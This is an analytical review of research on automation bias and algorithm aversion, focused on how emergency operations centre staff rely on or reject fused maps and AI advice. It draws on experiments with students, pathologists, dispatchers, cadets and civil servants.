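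Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at the other evidence, rather than because they look and then discount it. This is reasonable evidence that weak bias is the main problem, but the students' task was easy because they had both sources on the page with a reliability figure beside each. An EOC officer seldom has that figure. The averages also hide a split in the aircraft scenario, where some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. In the car and nuclear scenarios, where only one source called for action, students tended to follow that source even when it was less reliable. Because automated alerts usually tell people to act, some apparent automation bias may therefore be a preference for action.

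The best evidence for strong bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' account comes from a laboratory game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Each player judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate too. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had already judged the partner's record, so a failure to look at it cannot explain the change. They may have had a good reason to think an AI better than an expert at this game, but it is hard to see what it would be.

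Both forms depend on what counts as available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues include information that a person with the right expertise could recognise as contradictory by making a proper effort, but not information that exists somewhere in the system and would take an unreasonable effort to get. Ignoring the farmer's message is bias if it is one of six on the officer's screen, but probably not if it is one of 400 unread records and two people are on shift. In the second case, the county has a staffing problem that warnings about bias will not solve.

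### Complacency, anchoring and confirmation bias

Several other terms describe similar behaviour, and one incident can involve more than one of them.

| Term | What happens | With the flood map |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | An automated output, or its silence, takes the place of other evidence | The officer sends buses down a road that looks clear without reading a report of water on it |
| Complacency | People watch a machine less closely because it is running | Nobody notices that the shelter feed froze at noon |
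| Anchoring | An early number pulls later estimates towards it | The officer would have guessed 40 evacuees, sees the software's figure of 100 and settles on 70 |
| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already believe | The officer expects Mill Road to flood and so accepts the red line at once |

Complacency is the concept that overlaps most with automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that weak automation bias closely resembles it. Complacency concerns how well people monitor a machine, while automation bias concerns the decisions they make. An officer can therefore be complacent all night without making an error if the software works.

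Anchoring does not require a machine, because any number can act as an anchor. It also usually shifts an estimate part of the way instead of replacing it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure of the shift, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the officer in the table, the weight is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the officer had ignored the software and 1 if the officer had adopted its figure. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good, because it averages them. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Giving the software's figure half the weight is a problem if that figure is much worse than the officer's own.

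Confirmation bias begins with the person's own belief, whereas automation bias can pull a person away from a correct belief. When the map matches what the officer expected, researchers can't tell which bias is affecting the officer, so they have to see what the officer does when the map and the expectation conflict. An officer who permanently stops using the map after one conflict may have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion.

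### When following the map is reasonable

Suppose a bus gets stuck in floodwater on Ferry Lane, which the map showed as open. An inquiry accuses the officer who chose the route of automation bias. To support that charge, it would have to establish four things:

1. The map was wrong about Ferry Lane.
2. The officer chose the road because of the map.
3. Evidence against the map was within the officer's reach.
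4. That evidence was good enough that the officer should have looked for it, or followed it.

The map was wrong, but that alone is little evidence that the officer relied on it too much. Suppose the map covers 1,000 stretches of road and is right about 97% of them. An officer who always follows it will make 30 mistakes. An officer who instead relies on memory of which roads tend to flood, and is right about 80% of them, will make 200. With those figures, the officer was sensible to use the map and was unlucky that it was wrong about Ferry Lane.

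It is less clear that the map caused the decision. If Ferry Lane is the usual route to the shelter, the officer might have sent the bus that way without the map. The error would then be an ordinary mistake rather than automation bias, even though the officer was using a computer.

Now suppose that the officer did have contrary evidence, in the form of a recollection that Ferry Lane floods early, and overrode it. This looks like strong bias, but the numbers favour the officer. Assume that the map and the officer's memory make their mistakes independently. Among the 970 roads that the map has right, the officer's memory will be wrong about 20%, or 194. Among the 30 that the map has wrong, the memory will be right about 80%, or 24. The two therefore disagree on 218 roads, and the map is right in

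194 / 218 = 89% of them.

An officer who follows the map over a personal hunch is more likely to be right, even though that choice will be wrong in about one case in nine.

Better evidence reverses the result. Say that a live traffic camera, on the next screen, gives a correct picture of a road 199 times in 200. It will be wrong about roughly 5 of the 970 roads that the map has right, and it will be right about nearly all of the 30 that the map has wrong. The two disagree on about 35 roads, and the map is right in only

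5 / 35 = 14% of them.

The map's 97% record does not excuse an officer who sees brown water on the camera and sends the bus anyway. It is only a weak excuse for an officer who never glanced at the camera, since a glance takes so little time.

The 97% is also an average, and the officer may know that it does not apply to Ferry Lane. If the only gauge nearby washed away at noon, the map may show the road as open only because no data are coming in. An officer who grew up on Ferry Lane may also know it better than average, and may well be right about it more than 80% of the time.

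A reviewer suggested to Jovchevski and colleagues that people who abandon a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one may simply lack confidence in themselves, in which case deferring to a good system is rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. The officer knows that the scoring system's data include too few people with such incomes, yet accepts its high-risk score because the system has usually been right.

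The example is persuasive because the loan officer knew a specific reason to doubt the score. Many users know of no such reason, so a wrong outcome does not show that they trusted the system too much, just as the stuck bus does not.

### What a study has to show

Anyone who uses an imperfect system will follow some wrong advice, so researchers cannot distinguish automation bias from reasonable reliance just by counting how often people do so. They can also give the same task to people without the system, which shows whether the system caused the errors. Or they can make sure that participants had access to contrary evidence strong enough to outweigh the system's advice, which shows that the participants could have avoided the errors.

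In Skitka's main laboratory experiment, 80 students did a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and several gauges. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

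The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The events were easy to notice on the same instruments when students didn't expect a computer to announce them, so the aid must have caused most of the omissions.

On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. These errors can't be compared with an unaided group's, because people without an aid have no instructions to follow. But the students knew that the instruments were always right, so the aid's good record could not justify following it over the instruments.

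The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated it but still relied on it too much, which suggests that automation bias is not simply excessive trust. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, so removing it to eliminate the bias would have made their results worse. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they gave 83 correct responses on average, against 72 for the unaided students. Across all 100 events, they scored 88.7 against 83.7.

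The two groups' tracking scores did not differ significantly, so they do not support the argument that the students were right to ignore the gauges in order to concentrate on the joystick. The students would have done best to use the aid and keep looking at the gauges, and the unaided group's results suggest that this was possible. However, they were working in a laboratory with a few instruments in plain view, while an EOC officer's contrary evidence is usually scattered across several systems.

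### Does it still happen with current AI?

Most of the classic experiments used simple alarms and checklists, but two experiments published in 2026 look at reliance on AI by trained professionals.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images online. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from an AI model that detects and classifies cells. The model was real and made substantial errors of its own on about half of the images. As an image-recognition model, it resembles software that maps building damage more than it resembles a chatbot.

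The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test. In 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right unaided switched to a wrong answer in line with wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report 38 such cases in 560 estimates, compared with 29 in which good advice corrected a wrong answer. Judged by the 25% threshold, the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

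The 7% is an imprecise measure of bias. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds anyway. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later. Some of the 38 cases are probably ordinary inconsistency. On the other hand, the researchers divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher than 7% among the cases where an expert was right and the AI was wrong.

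Time pressure made the errors resulting from these switches larger, but it did not make the switches more frequent. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. If the same holds in an EOC, an officer on loan from another department would be at greater risk than a permanent staff member.

The other experiment had a better comparison. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from August 2026, describes how Rigissa Megalokonomou, Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Because the work and the grade were the same under both labels, only the teachers' belief about the source could explain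 a difference. The teachers also had the student's work in front of them, so they could see evidence that the grade was wrong.

The teachers corrected overly lenient grades at similar rates whoever had supposedly given them, but they were significantly less likely to correct overly harsh grades if they thought an AI had given them. Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

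This is fairly strong evidence of bias. A teacher might reasonably believe that AI grades more accurately than a colleague, but that belief should have made teachers less likely to change the lenient grades too, and it did not. But the experiment only tested a label on a single wrong grade, so it cannot show how teachers would treat a real system after months of seeing it succeed and fail.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who described themselves as confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This is consistent with the pathology result, because confidence with technology is different from confidence in one's own professional judgement. An emergency management office might well choose its most technically confident employee to run new mapping software, and that employee may not be the most likely to question it.

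## What has been found among emergency and security professionals

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers gave EOC staff a fused map with known errors to work from and recorded which errors they followed. The closest studies involve crisis analysts with no automated aid, dispatchers handling one call at a time, and military cadets identifying aircraft.

In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) review 51 peer-reviewed studies of people and AI working together in disasters. Much of the decision-support research they describe measures how well the software works rather than how people use it. One tool's developers reported how accurately it sorted tweets after an earthquake in Pakistan. Another tool, DisasterResponseGPT, drafts response plans within seconds for a person to approve, which leaves open how often that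 person would approve a bad plan. Domfeh and Dancy warn about overreliance and call for rigorous real-world evaluation.

The gap exists partly because researchers could not plant a false road closure on a county's map during a real flood. They could do so in the training exercises that centres already run.

### Crisis teams that found a fault and left it in

*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) reports a three-stage experiment held in The Hague in January 2020 with 24 people. Twenty-one were experienced practitioners from organisations such as the Red Cross and the mapping charity MapAction, and three were students, included because real crisis teams often have newcomers. The participants worked in three teams, each handling one fictional country in an epidemic modelled on the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016.

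The researchers planted a fault in the data by splitting the infection records of each country's worst-hit district among the team's members by month. One such district had 310 cases over four months. The analyst who received only the first month's records saw five cases, which made the district look like the least affected of 14. The team only had to combine its files to get the true total. The researchers also gave the number of beds in existing clinics to just one person per team and left that column empty for everyone else.

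In the first stage, the analysts had two and a half hours to turn the data into maps, tables and graphs. All three teams noticed that their infection records differed ("We have different datasets!" one analyst said), but none noticed the problem with the bed numbers. One team warned the other two about the infection records. Yet no team merged its files. Each team instead settled on one member's incomplete file and presented figures that were too low.

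Decision-makers joined the teams for the second stage and had an hour to decide where to put a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres. Some of them questioned the data, and one analyst admitted that team members had received different datasets, but nobody merged the files. "Indecision kills," said one decision-maker, who was used to deciding on very little data.

In the last stage, participants chose from ten summaries of new datasets, five supporting their choice of priority district and five opposing it. The 17 people in the analysis picked an average of 2.94 supporting summaries and 1.82 opposing ones, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias.

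That interpretation is open to question. A typical supporting summary reported that many health workers in the district had caught the disease, and a typical opposing one reported that few had. Someone trying to find where an epidemic is worst might ask for reports of many infections first, whatever they had decided earlier. Paulus and colleagues blame time pressure for the failure to merge the files, which is plausible, but they had no comparison team with more time.

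The first two stages give better evidence, at least that people can notice a fault without correcting it. All three teams knew about the fault and used the faulty figures anyway. However, this cannot be automation bias, because the teams had no automated output to follow. Software that joined the files by district would have produced the figure of 310 almost instantly. EOC staff who use a fused map they know to be wrong may be doing what these teams did with their own spreadsheets. To distinguish this from automation bias, a study would need a group working from hand-merged data.

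### Biases that emergency managers share with other people

Surveys of emergency managers have the same limitation. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues questioned 231 county emergency managers in the United States, about 17% of those they contacted. The managers imagined a forecast of a destructive flood threatening a community of 1,000 homes. Some read that 1 out of every 10 homes could be severely damaged, while others read that there was a 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged. More than 30% of the first group said the loss was not at all acceptable, compared with less than 15% of the second.

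Wernstedt and colleagues treat the two statements as numerically equivalent and conclude that the format swayed the managers. But the first statement suggests about 100 damaged homes, while the second could mean a one-in-ten chance of any damage at all, and some managers may have read it that way. Either explanation gives designers of a common operating picture a reason to test the wording of a probability on the people who will use it.

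*The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) reports online experiments with 21 crisis experts, 50 government and non-profit workers and 460 members of the public. The experts were the least biased group, but three biases still affected them significantly. They were prone to anchoring, the framing of a choice changed what they chose, and they thought they were less biased than other people.

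The last of these, the bias blind spot, could matter in an EOC, where an officer may accept that automation bias exists but think only colleagues have it. Confirmation bias is not among the three, although the practitioners in The Hague appeared to show it. Each study had about 20 people and the tasks differed, so this disagreement could easily be due to chance.

These experiments show that experience in emergency management does not remove ordinary decision biases, which makes it less likely that experience removes automation bias. They did not measure automation bias itself, because none of them gave people an automated aid.

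### Cardiac arrest alerts in a dispatch centre

Better evidence comes from dispatch. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical dispatch centre from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics handling real calls. During each call, a machine-learning model analysed the conversation and updated its estimate of the probability that the patient's heart had stopped every second. It generated an alert when the probability passed a set threshold.

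In 5,242 of these calls, the alert was randomly either shown on the dispatcher's main screen or hidden. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a doctor. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
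| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 (6.9%) | 32 (9.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, against 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its alerts also came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. In 22 calls, a dispatcher missed the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that a sensitive model is not enough if its users lack confidence in it.

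The dispatchers had a good reason for their lack of confidence, because most alerts were false. Only 1,110 of the calls were cardiac arrests of the kind the trial was concerned with, which is odds of about 1 to 151. The model flagged 85% of arrests and 2.6% of other calls, so an alert multiplied the odds by 0.85/0.026, or about 33:

1/151 × 33 = 33/151, a probability of about 18%.

More than four in five alerts were wrong, whereas dispatchers were right 56% of the time when they themselves decided that a call was a cardiac arrest. It was therefore reasonable for them to treat an alert as a hint.

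They may still have been wrong to ignore it, because an 18% chance that someone's heart has stopped may well justify sending help. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert, including the hidden ones, would have caught 54 more arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%, which a centre with spare vehicles might accept.

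The trial also left little room for improvement. It included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls without an alert. The researchers had planned to include enough calls to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 9.5. The observed gain of 2.6 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. A gain of 7 points would have eliminated most of the missed arrests, so the trial does not show that the alerts were useless.

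Another possible explanation, according to Blomberg and colleagues, is that dispatchers learned from the alerts. The same dispatchers handled calls with the alert shown and calls with it hidden, so they may have become better at recognising an arrest without it, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers also say that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

Blomberg and colleagues do not report the comparisons that would be most useful for studying automation bias. A dispatcher would make an omission error by taking the absence of an alert to mean that the patient's heart was still beating. The model missed 15% of arrests, but the trial excluded those calls because there was no alert to show or hide. A dispatcher would make a commission error by sending a full response because of a false alert. The trial could have measured this well, since it had 2,122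 false alerts on calls assigned to show them and 2,161 on calls assigned to hide them. However, the paper gives the responses to these calls only for both groups together, so we cannot tell whether seeing a false alert changed what dispatchers did.

Dispatchers' work also differs from that of an EOC. A dispatcher hears the main evidence from the caller and can ask another question, while an officer looking at a fused map may have to find out who sent a report before asking about it.

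### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

Military history has examples of people relying on faulty automation and of people rejecting correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile units relied on faulty automated identification and three people died. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

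Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an online task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described its source either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

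Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

But the rate at which people change their answers measures reliance, not bias, because a person who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have produced 2.5. Anyone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

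In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

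Those percentages understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The gap may be even wider among people whose first answer was correct. Only they could change to a wrong answer, and cadets were probably right more often at first, so they had more chances to be misled.

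The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in military decision-making and AI helped. However, the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and people who can do a task themselves need less advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public survey also took place three years earlier, in 2022, and many people's experience of AI changed a lot in between.

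One result does suggest that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The matched public sample changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups underused the AI far more than they overused it. These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four rounds in nine had AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The paper's total of 516 seems to include nearly all of these, but only about half, or 258, would have had correct advice.

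Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice. If all of these were real rejections, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89%. That is hard to believe, because the cadets got 77% right in practice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers do not fit this description. In most of the 229 rounds, the cadet and the AI had probably agreed from the start, so the cadet had nothing to change.

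The cadets' task resembles one small part of EOC work, in which an officer looks at an image and decides whether to accept the software's label. It did not test omission errors, because the cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets were students with an average age of about 23, not serving officers, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers.

### When the AI belongs to the attacker

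Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, studied a sample closer to EOC staff. Almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals took part in a simulation of a foreign government interfering in an election. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where Whyte works, says the participants came from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, but the article's abstract mentions only the United States.

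Some participants faced human hackers, some faced hackers who used AI as an aid, and some were told that an AI program was directing the whole attack. The first two groups mostly followed their training. The third group was more hesitant, doubted its training and asked for more intelligence before acting. However, a few participants, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely, responded to the AI-directed attack by taking reckless risks.

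In this simulation, the AI was the emergency professionals' opponent and they had no automated advice to accept or reject, so the results are not evidence about automation bias. An officer who asks for more information about an unfamiliar attacker may be acting sensibly. The simulation suggests that professionals' general beliefs about AI can change how they behave in a crisis, so a study of fusion software would benefit from asking about those beliefs beforehand.

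### Civil servants who overruled the score

The clearest contrary result comes from three online experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022). Two involved members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and were choosing which of three new teachers would lose their job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that it was 95% accurate.

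The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to follow. If automation bias means trusting a machine more than a person, those who thought the score came from an algorithm should have followed it more often.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
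| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The public showed no significant difference in how often they followed the algorithm and the consultants, but the civil servants followed the algorithm less often. The experiment with civil servants took place in February 2021, just after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. Tax authorities had selected families for fraud checks with an algorithm that took nationality into account, and had wrongly accused many of them. Among the 498 civil servants who had not previously known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant. The scandal therefore probably explains much of the civil servants' distrust, but it can't explain the results from the public, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc collected a year earlier.

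They also tested whether people follow advice selectively. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score if she had a Moroccan surname (12.3%) than a Dutch one (8.6%), whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Civil servants tested after the scandal showed the reverse pattern. The first result is only just significant, but it raises the possibility that EOC staff would question a damage report from one neighbourhood and accept the same report from another because it fits what they already think of the place. An average rate of reliance would hide this difference.

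### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly about what counts as automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than an equally accurate human. Someone who relies too much on both would not count as biased in their experiments. The military results are similar on this narrow question. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of recommendations from an AI and 6.1% of those from a human analyst, which was not a significant difference. The Greek teachers described earlier did treat AI differently, but only when its grades were too harsh.

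The Dutch task also had no correct answer. Around 80% of participants from the public dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, overruling a score that was supposedly 95% accurate. If the score was that accurate, they may have relied on it too little. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no special deference to algorithms, but that does not mean their participants trusted the score appropriately.

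The studies also differ in how easily people could find evidence against the advice.

| Study | Setting | Time pressure | Where the contrary evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Online survey, public and civil servants | None | In the same table as the score |
| Kahn and colleagues | Online survey, military cadets and public | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | In the picture of the aircraft |
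| Blomberg and colleagues | Dispatch centre | A live emergency call | In what the caller said |
| Skitka's flight task | Laboratory, students | Several tasks at once | On gauges that students had to keep checking |

The Dutch participants and the students who read Skitka's written scenarios received both sources side by side, and neither group favoured the machine much. Errors were much more common in Skitka's flight task, where students had to look for the contrary evidence while doing something else. Skitka considered failure to look for such evidence the main cause of commission errors, but the Dutch experiments could not have detected it.

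The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. However, the pathologists in the previous section did not switch to a wrong answer more often under time pressure. They could judge the tissue without the AI, and extra time may help most when people are still forming a judgment.

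Skill at the task may explain how readily people follow AI advice as much as profession does. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Cadets were better than the public at identifying aircraft, and dispatchers recognised most cardiac arrests without help. An experienced county officer may be just as hard to mislead about a road that floods every spring. But the same officer has much less information for judging a software report of damage in an area nobody has reached yet, and any evidence that the report is wrong may be in a message nobody has had time to open.

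## Why trust falls after a visible error

An officer who knows the county's roads is hard to mislead about them, but is also the most likely to notice an error on the map, and may then stop using the map. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

The condition about outperforming matters because, if the map is wrong more often than the phone calls that replace it, an officer who drops it has made a good decision. Some definitions are looser. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, defines aversion as unwillingness to accept advice or decisions from algorithms, which would count that officer as averse too. The experiments below took place in laboratories or online, mostly with students and members of the public, so none is direct evidence about EOC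 staff.

### Betting against the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report the best-known experiments, five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which the student would finish. A statistical model also predicted this from the same facts. In the other two, participants predicted how US states rank by number of airline passengers.

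The first study divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions about students and saw the true result after each. The second saw the model's 15 predictions and the true results, the third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

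Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions. Yet those who had watched the model make forecasts were significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people watched both the model and a human make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Pride in their own work cannot fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions.

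In the first study, participants' confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale after they watched it perform. Their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own predictions fail, even though their errors were usually larger than the model's. In another study, people were more confident in their own predictions and less inclined to use the model when they only had to come within 20 percentiles of the correct answer. Officers may likewise be quickest to drop the software on tasks that feel easy.

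The loss of confidence was more reasonable than it sounds, because the admissions model was poor. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, which is barely better than guessing "50th percentile" for every student. That guess would have missed by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. Participants had seen the model perform this poorly, and their mistake was to prefer their own predictions, which missed by about 27.

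The airline model was much better, missing by about four ranks while participants missed by eight, and the aversion was weaker in that study. Calculated from the published test statistics, the correlation between having watched both forecasters and rejecting the model is 0.38 in the first admissions study and 0.15 in the larger airline study. The studies also differed in their participants and payment, but people do seem to respond to how bad the errors are.

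Participants in all five studies learned the right answer after each practice prediction, whereas EOC staff usually learn only about the errors they happen to notice.

### One piece of bad advice

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, studied what happens when a good advisor gives bad advice. In the conference version of the work, as reported in Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans*, 160 undergraduates made forecasts for scheduling hospital operating rooms, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. The students reported trusting both equally at the start. After one piece of faulty advice, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the specialist's fell by only about five percentage points.

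Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally prefer human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. A county that surveys its staff before installing fusion software could therefore find that they welcome it, and still see them abandon it after it first gives them bad information.

Trust may also depend on what the software replaced. In an experiment in Prahl (2018), *Mortal Versus Machine*, participants made 20 forecasts and got a new advisor halfway through. An automated advisor that replaced a human had more influence at first than one that replaced another automated advisor, but less after giving bad advice. If an EOC replaces the person who plotted reports by hand with software, staff might likewise trust it more at first and then lose trust more sharply. The experiment is limited evidence for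 this, because students spent only a few minutes with an advisor labelled human or automated, whereas EOC staff may have worked with their colleague for years.

### Blatant mistakes

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments that offer the closest evidence on the kind of visible error EOC staff find on a map. In the paper, a blatant mistake is one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In the first experiment, participants avoided an algorithm that made such mistakes. In the second and fourth, participants were more averse to an algorithm after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and a large language model in a reasoning task. The third experiment directly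 replicated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found there. The conference abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the size of the difference between blatant and less obvious mistakes is unclear.

Participants in the second and fourth experiments avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. This conflicts with the earlier finding that people forgive a human advisor. One possible reason is that the students were unfamiliar with the hospital forecasts. If they could not tell how bad the advice was, they may have assumed that a specialist had good reasons for it. That is harder to assume when the mistake is blatant.

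Even if people lose trust after any blatant mistake, by a person or by software, software has a disadvantage because it makes mistakes that a person plotting reports by hand would not, such as putting a Florida power cut in Antarctica. A program would then lose more trust than a clerk with the same error rate, because more of its errors look absurd.

Trust would also be a poor guide to accuracy. A map with two absurd errors could lose more trust than a map with twenty plausible ones. A vendor could increase trust in its product by filtering out every point outside the county, but the wrong closures inside the county would remain. The filter is worth having, but staff should not assume it has also removed the plausible errors.

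Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that boosting participants' expertise weakened the effect of blatant mistakes. Perhaps people who understand a task can judge the rest of the output for themselves, so they have less need to judge it by one mistake.

### A flood forecast that people forgave

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, used a task much closer to emergency management and did not find aversion. Participants in an online experiment decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river to protect a city from flooding. In each of ten rounds, they forecast the water level, saw an advisor's forecast, revised their own and then learned the true level. They lost money for every centimetre of error in either direction. The advisor was labelled either "an algorithm" or "an expert", but the forecasts were identical. The first was badly wrong, and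 anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

The analysis covered 87 people and used the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves towards an advisor's figure. Between the first and second rounds, the change in this weight did not differ significantly between the algorithm and expert groups. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, a large difference given that the average weight was 0.36.

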